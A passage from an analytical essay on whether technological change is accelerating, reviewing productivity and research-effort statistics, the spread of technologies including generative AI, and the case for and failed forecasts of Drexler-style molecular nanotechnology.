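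TFP has improved less. The St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* lists annual growth of 3.9% in 2021, –1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The swings in the first two years probably reflect the pandemic more than any change in technology. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*, shows growth of 1.1% over the year to mid-2026, but a fall of 0.4% when adjusted for how intensively firms were using their workers and machines. Quarterly estimates are noisy, but these show no sign of acceleration.

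The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has moved from slow to fast productivity growth. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57% judging by labour productivity, but only 21% judging by TFP. Spending on AI may explain the difference. When a company buys computers or builds a data centre, its workers have more equipment, which can raise output per hour without raising TFP.

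In the mid-1990s, labour productivity also grew faster than TFP before both grew quickly. With data only up to 1997, the bank economists' model gives a similarly uncertain result, even though a boom had already begun. Today's weak TFP figures therefore don't rule out a coming boom driven by AI. But in Gordon's figures, TFP grew only a little more than half as fast in 1994–2004 as in 1920–70, so even a repeat of the internet boom would leave TFP growth well below its 1920–70 rate.

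### Whether free digital goods fill the gap

Output statistics are based on what people pay, so they omit most of the benefit of search engines, online maps and Wikipedia. People in the technology industry have argued that the apparent slowdown comes from failing to measure these gains.

If mismeasurement explained the slowdown in productivity growth, the uncounted gains would have to be very large. Fortune (2016) reported that American output would have been $3 trillion a year higher, or about $9,000 per person, if productivity had kept growing as it did around the turn of the millennium. It described two studies that rejected mismeasurement as the explanation, one of which found that better measurement would make growth look slower.

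The economist Chad Syverson reasoned that if free digital goods had caused the slowdown, it should be larger in countries where information technology matters more to the economy. He found no such pattern. The other three tests he described in an article for Chicago Booth also went against the mismeasurement explanation.

Other economists have tried to value the goods directly. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported surveys that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. The median answer was about $17,500 a year for search engines and $8,400 for email. Taken at face value, either amount would fill most or all of the $9,000 gap.

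These sums measure how much a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay, which output statistics have never included. People would presumably also demand large sums to give up running water or antibiotics. Unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they grew faster after it began than before. Search engines were already in wide use by 2004, so much of their benefit came too early to explain the slowdown. For Facebook, which was founded that year, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the benefit would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Productivity growth slowed by 0.78 points after 2006, so it would take between seven and sixteen such services to make up the difference.

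Gordon thinks the statistics missed even more before 1970 than they have since. They left out most of the value of indoor toilets, clean water and surviving infancy. The official consumer price index didn't include cars until the mid-1930s, after they had become much cheaper and better. If he is right, accurate figures for the whole century would make the slowdown look worse.

### More researchers for the same growth

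Innovation has not slowed for lack of effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide economic growth into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the number of researchers. Since research also requires equipment, the paper divides total research spending by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the United States, this number has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by somewhat less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

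The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held well from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took the industry about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the beginning. The estimate ranges from 8 to 26 times for the industry as a whole, depending on which companies and research are counted. For Intel alone it is 347 times, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

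Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the companies in a large sample. New technologies can offer easy improvements after older ones run out of them, as electricity did after steam, but they haven't made up for the decline. If they had, research productivity would have held steady for the economy as a whole even as it fell within each field, but the 41-fold fall is for the whole economy. New technologies came closest to making up the difference in the 1990s, when research productivity rose slightly during the computer and internet boom.

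Some of the 41-fold fall in research productivity could be due to researchers duplicating one another's work. Bloom and colleagues consider a case in which the output of ideas rises only with the three-quarters power of the number of researchers. A 23-fold increase in researchers then counts as about a 10.5-fold increase, and research productivity still falls about 19-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a more basic objection, to the word "harder", and calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold. The next doubling would add three million times as many transistors as the first, with only 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, researchers had become far more productive. Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition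 is a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

Their definition is the relevant one, though, for a forecast of accelerating change. Research effort has had to double about every 16 years just to keep the growth rate constant, and a rising rate would require more. About one American worker in a hundred is a researcher. If the number of researchers kept growing at that pace, 4.3% a year, and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would be a researcher in a little over a century. Other countries can supply more researchers for a while, and AI may do some of the work, but the growth rate's persistence so far doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

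### Faster spread

There is much better evidence that the spread of technologies has accelerated. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. In 2010 they reported that technologies arrived an average of 45 years after their invention, but that newer ones arrived sooner. Steamships took more than a century on average, and personal computers about 15 years.

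Part of this difference arises because the data end in the early 2000s. A technology invented in the 1980s couldn't have a measured delay of much more than twenty years, even if some countries took longer to adopt it. But the trend also appears among older technologies, such as railways and cars, which had plenty of time to reach every country.

Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon new technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

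Even when people adopt a technology quickly, they may take decades to learn to use it well. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers hadn't raised productivity. His example was the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

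The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, run only the ones they needed, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this usually meant building a new factory, and the old ones still made money. American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. David attributed roughly half of that decade's acceleration to the growing use of electric motors.

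People have adopted AI tools far more quickly than they did electricity or computers. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Only 20% used a personal computer three years after the first IBM PC, and 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison slightly favors AI, because anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free, while early computer users had to buy an expensive machine.

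Use at work has been shallower. In the same surveys, people spent only about 6% of all working hours using generative AI. When the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, the share that said yes rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18% by the end of the year. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) describes AI's effect on productivity as still uncertain and warns that "transformations take time". If firms have to reorganise around AI as they did around the electric motor, we can infer little about its eventual effect from the productivity figures for 2026. But the analogy doesn't show that a large effect is coming, since plenty of technologies have had no delayed boom.

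### How all three can be true

Technologies can spread faster even as productivity growth slows and research effort rises, because how fast a technology spreads is separate from how much it raises output. An invention that raises output by 20% but takes fifty years to spread adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period. One that raises output by only 2% but spreads in five years adds about the same amount each year, but only for five years, and its total effect is a tenth as large.

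An economy that relied on inventions of the second kind would need a new one every five years to keep growing at the same rate. A historian who listed them would find that revolutions had become ten times as frequent, although growth hadn't accelerated. If each invention also took more research than the last, the economy would need more and more researchers to keep up the pace. This example is much simpler than the real economy, but it shows that revolutions can come closer together because each one has a smaller effect.

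Perhaps the great acceleration was real but is now over. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) proposed that the singularity had already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and had ended by the close of 1918. He went through the features that people expect of a future singularity and found each of them in the Industrial Revolution. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and people's lives became bound up with machines. Markets and bureaucracies appeared as vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

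Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", and a checklist of broad features can fit many periods. But it is a useful reminder that an upheaval can be unprecedented without leading to an even faster one. His end date is harder to defend, since both American productivity and world population grew fastest after 1918. DeLong takes up the idea but divides the history into a period that opened up new possibilities, from 1750 to 1870, and one that changed how people actually worked and lived, from 1870 to 2010. The second period includes both growth peaks.

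## Why molecular nanotechnology was placed next in the series

Even if innovation has slowed since 1970, a sufficiently powerful technology could end the slowdown. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) presents molecular nanotechnology as such a technology, one that could raise output so much that earlier trends would hardly matter.

### How the machines would work

Chemists usually make things by mixing huge numbers of molecules, which react when they happen to collide in the right way. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to develop the idea of molecular nanotechnology, proposed using machines to control where each reaction takes place.

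A tool tip a few atoms wide would pick up a small, reactive molecule. An arm would move the tip to a chosen site on an unfinished part and press the molecule into place. If the molecule bonded more strongly to the part than to the tip, it would stay behind when the arm withdrew, and the tip would go back for another. A designer would control the part's shape by programming the sequence of positions.

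The arm has to be stiff because heat makes everything at this scale vibrate. Its typical displacement is

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $k_s$ is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times floppier wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, more than that distance, and would often hit the wrong atom. Drexler's designs therefore use diamond and similar materials, although Works in Progress notes that even diamond would be rubbery in such small pieces.

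GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, lists Drexler's performance calculations. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about $5\times10^{25}$ atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, the factory would need about five million billion devices working at once.

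These devices would make only tiny parts. Larger machines would join the parts into blocks, still larger ones would join the blocks, and so on. If the parts became ten times as wide at each stage, eight stages would take them from one nanometre to ten centimetres.

The smallest machines don't need to take up much of the factory. An arm a tenth as long, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. It handles parts with a thousandth of the volume, but a thousand such arms fit in the space of the larger one. Together they process ten times as much material in the same time.

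### From Feynman to *Radical Abundance*

In a 1959 talk to the American Physical Society, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested reaching the molecular scale by shrinking ordinary tools. An operator would use remote-controlled hands to make a set a quarter of the size, use those to make a still smaller set in the same proportion, and so on. About fourteen rounds would reduce a 20-centimetre hand to a nanometre. Works in Progress points out that people have always used crude tools to make more precise ones. But the talk started no research programme, and Hall says it was nearly forgotten by the time Drexler had the idea independently.

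Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, started from biology. Living cells already contain molecular motors, pumps and driveshafts made of protein. They also contain ribosomes, which build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that an RNA strand specifies. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory machine takes two and a half minutes to add one. Drexler proposed designing new proteins to serve as machine parts. Because protein machines work only in water and within a narrow temperature range, he planned to use them to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials.

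Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made molecular nanotechnology famous. Its central machine was the "assembler", a programmable device too small to see. In one example, assemblers in a vat grow a rocket engine from dissolved chemicals. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* remarks that the scheme sounds absurd until one thinks of whales, which are also large and complicated. One edition of *Engines of Creation* had the subtitle *Challenges and Choices of the Last Technological Revolution*, which presents nanotechnology as the last revolution in the series, not just the next.

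*Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on Drexler's doctoral research, proposed machinery fixed in place inside a factory instead of a swarm of assemblers in a vat. GiveWell reports that he considers this analysis more certain than his earlier account of assemblers, and that he now calls building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. Some of his critics continued to attack the earlier version.

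In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler placed atomically precise manufacturing beside the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions. He explained the comparison with the information revolution in an essay for the Oxford Martin School. Computers use billions of tiny electronic devices to arrange bits, and his factories would use trillions of tiny mechanical devices to arrange atoms and molecules. This comparison is about how the two technologies work and doesn't depend on the dates of earlier revolutions.

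### Machines that copy themselves

A single molecular machine would be useless for making anything large. The chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known critic, calculated that one machine adding a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material.

Drexler's solution was to have the machines build more machines. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined a device of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. The two devices then build two more, and so on. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are $2^{36}$ devices, or about 68 billion.

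If the 68 billion replicators consisted mostly of carbon, together they would weigh little more than a milligram. Another ten hours of doubling would bring them to nearly a hundred tonnes. Drexler observed that they would outweigh the Earth within two days, except that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

Later estimates give longer doubling times. *Nanosystems* describes production systems that double their capital in less than 10,000 seconds. Hall imagines a desktop factory that copies itself once a day, which would produce about four for every person on Earth after five weeks. For construction, he suggests that a well-planned system of factories and robots could double every four hours.

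Elsewhere in the same primer, Hall warns that bottlenecks would slow everything down. A motor that spins a million times faster doesn't speed up a factory if the next machine can't use its output. He suggests Moore's law, with a doubling time of about a year and a half, as a rate that already reflects most real-world bottlenecks. That is more than three thousand times slower than doubling every four hours. It would still be extremely fast for a whole economy, but copying speed alone doesn't determine how fast an economy would grow.

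### Rebuilding America in a week

Hall and Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, separately estimated that mature systems could rebuild the capital stock of the United States, including every building, road and vehicle, in a week. Works in Progress values that stock at roughly $80 trillion. Producing that much every week would amount to about $4,200 trillion a year, or around 160 times American GDP in 2022.

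The estimate is compatible with the doubling time in *Nanosystems*. Everything Americans have built weighs about 100 billion tonnes, assuming a very rough 300 tonnes per person. One kilogram of machinery that doubled every 10,000 seconds would reach that mass in a little over five days if nothing slowed the doubling.

Energy would limit the speed of production. Hall says that a one-kilogram factory could make a kilogram of product in an hour using about a kilowatt of power. At that rate, making 100 billion tonnes would take as much electricity as the United States generates in more than twenty years. Using it all in a week would release heat equal to about a third of the average sunshine on the country.

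Raw materials are a problem too. Hall expects factories to take most of their atoms from the air, as plants do, or from a piped supply. If the new buildings and roads were mostly carbon from the air, they would use about a ninth of the carbon in the atmosphere. Hall warns that removing too much carbon dioxide could starve plants and cool the climate.

If the products weighed a hundredth as much, the job would need only about three months' worth of American electricity. Supplying that in a week would still take about twelve times the output of the country's power stations. Some structures, such as dams, also rely partly on their weight to work.

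The one-week figure also leaves out design and land. Hall says that the whole development would need a blueprint before it started. Every new building needs a site, and in a city another building is probably already there. In a mailing-list discussion called *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, someone asked Hanson what could limit progress if nanotechnology helped to make better nanotechnology. He replied that feedback guarantees only that change will happen at some speed, and that imagining, designing, testing and marketing such complex machines would all take time.

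Even if all this were possible, output wouldn't be 160 times as valuable, because people would want each new copy of the capital stock less than the first. Few would pay for a second motorway beside every existing one, for example. The calculation assumes that every copy would be worth the same, so it mainly measures how much the machines could make.

### Cheap goods without cheap labour

Hanson's objection that nanotechnology would cheapen only manufacturing capital depends on that capital being a small part of the economy. In *Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary*, another mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2000) estimated that manufacturing made up about 17% of the American economy and that physical capital of all kinds earned about 20% of income. The physical capital used in manufacturing therefore earned only about 3.5% of income. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he put manufacturing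 at less than 10% of GDP.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people always spend the same share of their income, $s$, on a certain group of goods, however cheap those goods become. If the industries that make them become $m$ times as productive, total output is multiplied by

$$m^{s}$$

The next table shows the effect of a thousandfold improvement. The last two rows use approximate current shares of American GDP.

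| What becomes a thousand times as productive | Share of the economy | Output afterwards compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital used in manufacturing | 3.5% | 1.3 times |
| All manufacturing | 10% | 2 times |
| Manufacturing, farming, mining, energy, construction and transport | 22% | 4.6 times |

The gain in the bottom row would count as a technological revolution, but it is far below 160 times. It is also a one-time gain, equal to about 45 years of growth for a world economy that doubles every twenty years. Once the new factories were everywhere, growth would return to its old rate unless something else had changed.

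The assumption of constant spending is generous in one respect, since people have tended to spend a smaller share of their income on food and clothing as these became cheaper. But people can also find new uses for very cheap goods. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of a book by supporters of nanotechnology, gives the example of calculation, which was slow and expensive when it required a trained mathematician and became ubiquitous once computers made it cheap. The chapter also predicts that many service and information industries will continue in a world with nanotechnology, which supports Hanson's point.

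Cheap factories don't necessarily make cheap products. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* begins with a mild scenario in which manufacturers can place some atoms where they want. It then adds general-purpose factories, small factories in or near people's homes, factories so cheap that they usually sit idle, and finally factories that can copy themselves in much less than a year. Hanson considers the milder scenarios more likely. Even if factories were cheap enough to sit idle, customers would still pay for energy, raw materials, waste disposal, marketing and regulation, and the fixed cost of design would be a major expense, as it is for software and music.

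*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* takes the objection further. Hanson argues there that factories can already double their physical capital in a few weeks or months, but society can't produce workers nearly as fast, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If machines could replace almost all workers, output would become proportional to the amount of capital:

$$Y = AK$$

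Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $A$ is output per unit of capital. Reinvesting a fixed share of output makes the economy grow at a constant and possibly very high rate, with no shortage of workers to slow it down. Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or so.

A defender of nanotechnology can reply that the new factories would also make robots, as Hall proposes. But robots need something to control them, and Hall looks to generative AI for help with design. Rapid growth would then depend on AI as well as nanotechnology, and AI may be more important. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, place nanotechnology third, after people working under AI direction and fully autonomous robot factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, from a series on LessWrong, says that automating labour would produce unprecedented physical growth even if production technology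 otherwise stood still. If these projections are right, the economy could speed up without nanotechnology, and Hanson's figures suggest that nanotechnology couldn't speed it up alone.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the machines were impossible and gave two reasons in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*.

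Smalley called his first objection "fat fingers". A chemical reaction depends on a dozen or so neighbouring atoms as well as the two that form a bond. He argued that a machine would need a separate arm to control each of them. Arms are themselves made of atoms, and that many can't fit around a site a nanometre across.

The second problem was "sticky fingers". Atoms on the arm would stick to the atom it was carrying, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place.

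Drexler and several colleagues replied that no one had proposed a separate finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without such fingers, by holding molecules in the right position while they react. This is a good answer to the first objection in its original form, because life would be impossible if reactions needed that many fingers.

The answer to the second objection is to choose a tip that holds the molecule more weakly than the finished part does. If the only question is whether the molecule stays on the tip or moves to the part, the chance that it stays on the tip is roughly

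$$e^{-\Delta E/k_BT}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the difference in energy between the two positions. At room temperature, a difference of about 15% of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond keeps failures to one in a billion. But a reactive molecule may also bond to the wrong atom or rearrange itself, and this formula doesn't count those mistakes.

The dispute continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes need water, so machines built around them could make the kinds of things living organisms make, but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, because conveyors and arms would move molecules into place. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together isn't enough to make them react as intended, since many atoms have to move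 in the right way at once.

By then, they disagreed about whether a stiff tip that can move in only a few directions can guide enough different reactions, reliably enough, to build useful machinery. Neither man had an experiment that could settle this. Umbrello and Baum (2018) point out in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that researchers have moved single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes, so it is sometimes possible to pick up an atom and let go of it, but that falls far short of a factory. None of the people GiveWell interviewed considered the exchange conclusive.

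Ribosomes are also weaker evidence for Drexler's factories than supporters suggest. They prove that molecular machines can follow instructions and build complex products. But they are soft, work in water, and make flexible chains that then fold, whereas Drexler's machines would be stiff, work in dry conditions and build solid parts directly. Works in Progress, which is sympathetic to the idea, compares ribosomes to birds, which proved that flight was possible. Aeroplanes work differently from birds, and flapping machines have never been nearly as useful.

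### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked for an independent opinion, which the National Research Council gave in its review of American nanotechnology research. The relevant chapter, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), followed a workshop with outside experts in February 2005. The committee had to judge the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a mechanical arm to place them. It considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing separately.

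The review found that self-assembly works for simple materials and devices. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reports that, according to the review, no one had demonstrated it for more complex ones, because errors become more likely as complexity grows.

Drexler's factories face the same difficulty. If each placement has a probability $p$ of going wrong, the chance of making a part with $N$ placements and no errors is

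$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a part requires a billion placements and the error rate is one in a billion, the part has a 37% chance of having no errors. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance is effectively zero. Even at one in a million billion, a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 billion errors, so a factory would have to find and discard faulty parts or tolerate many faults.

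The committee discussed Drexler's proposal in about four pages. GiveWell reports that the committee found no specific mistake in his calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. It concluded that no one could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Drexler's Oxford essay overstates the assessment by calling it favourable. The committee thought the idea was worth testing, but it declined to endorse the numbers the growth argument depends on. Machines that ran a thousand times slower than Drexler calculated, or needed a thousand times the energy, might still be possible, but they could not rebuild a country in a week.

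Other scientists were also divided. Britain's Royal Society reported that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, though GiveWell observes that its report cited few sources and mainly addressed the older idea of assemblers. The physicist Philip Moriarty told GiveWell that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that soft, protein-based machines could ever build the stiff ones. Most of those interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but it is unclear whether they meant the fast, self-copying form.

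### Knowing when without knowing which

Suppose, despite all the problems with the historical record, that the gaps between revolutions did support a forecast. The probability that nanotechnology brings the next revolution by some date would still be the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{a revolution by then}) \times P(\text{it is nanotechnology, given a revolution})$$

The gaps between past revolutions are evidence only about the chance that another one comes. If they raised that chance from 30% to 60%, and nanotechnology had a 10% chance of being the revolution that came, the chance of a nanotechnology revolution would rise from 3% to 6%. The 10% has to be estimated from chemistry, engineering and economics. If the machines can't work, it is zero, even if a revolution seems overdue.

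Extrapolating Drexler's own series doesn't give a sensible date for atomically precise manufacturing. If farming is dated to 9000 BCE, industry to 1771 and computers to 1945, the two gaps are about 10,770 and 174 years. If the next gap shrank by the same factor, it would be less than three years, so atomically precise manufacturing should have arrived in about 1948, more than a decade before Feynman's talk. This doesn't count against Drexler, because he used the earlier revolutions to show how large a change in production can be, not to calculate when another would come.

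Even Hall, who relies on the pattern, recalls that around the turn of the century, leading nanotechnology researchers were unsure whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first. Knowing about farming, printing and computers didn't help them decide. Hall now says AI came first, and he bases this on what happened in AI research.

He still calls mature nanotechnology "absolutely inevitable", on the grounds that physics allows it and laboratories are moving towards it. But a technology that physics allows may still be impractical, expensive or far off. Drexler's essay compares his proposal to spaceflight, which engineers knew to be possible decades before anyone achieved it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocketry in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik reached orbit. His equation correctly showed that a rocket could get there, but he couldn't have used it to predict when one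 would.

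## What became of the nanotechnology forecasts

Many people who wrote about molecular nanotechnology predicted when it would arrive. Most of the predicted dates have passed and the machines have not been built, though in 2026 a Canadian company reported carrying out some of the chemistry such machines would need.

### Forty years of dates

According to the blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would arrive within thirty years. He and two co-authors were more cautious in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), where they warned that nobody can calculate a technology's timetable from the laws of nature. They guessed that general-purpose assemblers would "likely" come in the early decades of the twenty-first century, "perhaps in the first". They also quoted John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, who thought the nanotechnology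 revolution might come during the 1990s.

Two other forecasts from that decade relied on trends in electronics. A 1993 prediction in *Wired*, recorded in Elon University's database of forecasts, was that devices would shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million supercomputers would fit in a pocket. In December 1999, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard predicted in Physics World's *Industrial revolutions in the 21st century* that nanoscale science would start at least one major industrial revolution within 20 years. This target was easier than Drexler's because it relied on molecules that assemble themselves and didn't need machines to place them.

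Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a US House committee that most technology would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s, and that people would then make almost any product for pennies per pound. Two years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, as the physicist Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines).

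The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's case for immediate government action depended on molecular manufacturing arriving soon. *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) repeated the center's original claim that the technology might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015, and almost certainly would by 2020. In August 2003 Chris Phoenix, the center's director of research, had "very little doubt" that it would come within three decades, and thought it could take as little as ten years.

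The most official forecast appeared in March 2007, in a study for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress called *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. The Foresight Institute welcomed it and identified its apparent author as Joseph V. Kennedy, a senior economist. The study divides nanotechnology into five stages:

- Passive materials, such as the particles in transparent sunscreen (2000–2005).
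- Materials that respond to their surroundings (2005–2010).
- Systems of devices that work together (2010–2015).
- "Molecular nanosystems", with devices designed at the level of molecules and atoms (2015–2020).
- "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

The first four came from Mihail Roco, who had chaired the government's subcommittee on nanotechnology, and the study added the fifth. *Nanotechnology's Future*, in Scientific American, also puts molecular nanosystems after 2015–2020.

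| Forecast | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* | Assemblers within 30 years | Failed in 2016 |
| Drexler and co-authors, 1991 | Assemblers likely in the early decades of the century, perhaps the first | First decade missed; otherwise open |
| Walker, 1991 | Revolution may come in the 1990s | Failed |
| *Wired*, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices around 2015 | Failed |
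| Physics World, 1999 | Nanoscale science starts an industrial revolution within 20 years | Failed in 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Most technology is nanotechnology by the 2020s; products for pennies per pound | Neither has happened; three years of the decade remain |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003 | Likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | Failed |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Within three decades, perhaps in ten years | Ten years missed; open until 2033 |
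| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Failed |
| Tahan, 2006 | Atom-by-atom nanotechnology in 2030–50, with a question mark | Open |
| Joint Economic Committee study, 2007 | Molecular nanosystems in 2015–2020 | Failed |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, revised by 2008 | Almost certain by 2020–2025 | Failed |

Eight of the twelve forecasts have failed, and the dates for the other four have not yet passed. The latest date came from Tahan, a sceptic who called this kind of nanotechnology "completely imaginary at this stage".

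According to its two entries, the center thought in early 2003 that the technology was likely within twelve years. Five years later, it had moved all its dates back by about five years, so the wait was no shorter. Treder was encouraged anyway, because he thought mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", but he didn't name any of them.

In the study for Congress, the forecast that sounded most fanciful came closest to being right. It described nanodevices that would roam the body and repair the DNA of damaged cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia corrected a mutation in a baby's liver cells using gene-editing molecules delivered in fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across. But the treatment came from biotechnology, and the particles are nothing like the study's main example, a single product that generates power, processes information and moves by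 itself.

### Where the dates came from

Several of these forecasts relied on the idea that technology in general was speeding up. The Joint Economic Committee study begins with the futurist Alvin Toffler, who argued in 1970 that change was accelerating too fast for people and institutions to adapt. It concedes that the upheaval he predicted hadn't come, but suggests that nanotechnology may mean it "has merely been delayed", a defense that would keep any prediction from being proved wrong.

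The study also claims that the growth rate of any exponential curve eventually becomes almost infinite. That is true of hyperbolic growth, but an exponential curve has no special point, in 2020 or any other year. The study more sensibly predicts that daily life will change much more slowly than science, partly because organisations take time to adapt.

The Physics World article extrapolated from computer chips, which had gone through seven generations in 21 years, each with four times as many transistors as the last. It expected similar growth in nanoscale science, but warned that exponential progress makes forecasts unreliable because an error of a few days can grow into years. However, a forecast that starts a few days late on a fixed exponential curve stays a few days late, but the error grows if the doubling time is wrong. The chips' 14 doublings took 21 years at 18 months each, and would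 have taken 28 years at two years each.

Kurzweil told Congress that electronic and mechanical technologies were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 31 in two decades. The gate of a transistor, the part that switches it on and off, was about 60 nanometres long in advanced chips at the time. At Kurzweil's rate, it would have been about 2 nanometres by 2023, but it was still roughly 15. Manufacturers sold "3-nanometre" chips by then, but that number is a label and doesn't measure any part of the chip.

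Even perfect miniaturisation wouldn't have produced Drexler's machines. *Unbounding the Future*, which he co-wrote, explains that chipmakers deposit and remove atoms in bulk, without regard for where each one goes. They were trying to make smaller features, whereas molecular nanotechnology had to build larger structures, since chemists could already make small molecules, so shrinking transistors was progress on a different task.

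Extrapolation doesn't explain all of these failures. Phoenix based his forecast on how useful molecular manufacturing would be and how much easier it was becoming to develop, and the center's dates were wrong too. Enthusiasts may expect their own technology too soon, whatever method they use.

### A field defined by size

Whether nanotechnology failed depends partly on what the word means. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, with $500 million to start. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* notes that he quoted Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. But the initiative defined its field as understanding and controlling matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, particularly where materials gain new properties because of their small size.

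Sunscreens, stain-resistant cloth and computer chips all qualify as nanotechnology. So does some medieval stained glass, which gets its colour from tiny particles of gold. Drexler and his co-authors warned in 1991 that using the word for very small microtechnology would cause "considerable confusion".

Tahan wrote in 2006 that government funding managers had largely defined the field, and that most of it was existing research in materials science and solid-state physics. His examples included coatings, nanoparticles, transistors and the magnetic materials in hard drives. He thought "nanotechnology" had become a marketing term for the belief that the physical sciences needed more money. About a third of the initiative's budget went to the National Science Foundation, which mainly supports basic research, and the military received about 28% of federal nanotechnology funding in 2005.

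US agencies have spent more than $40 billion under the National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to Open Philanthropy, even carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes don't count as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them can make large objects to a programmed design.

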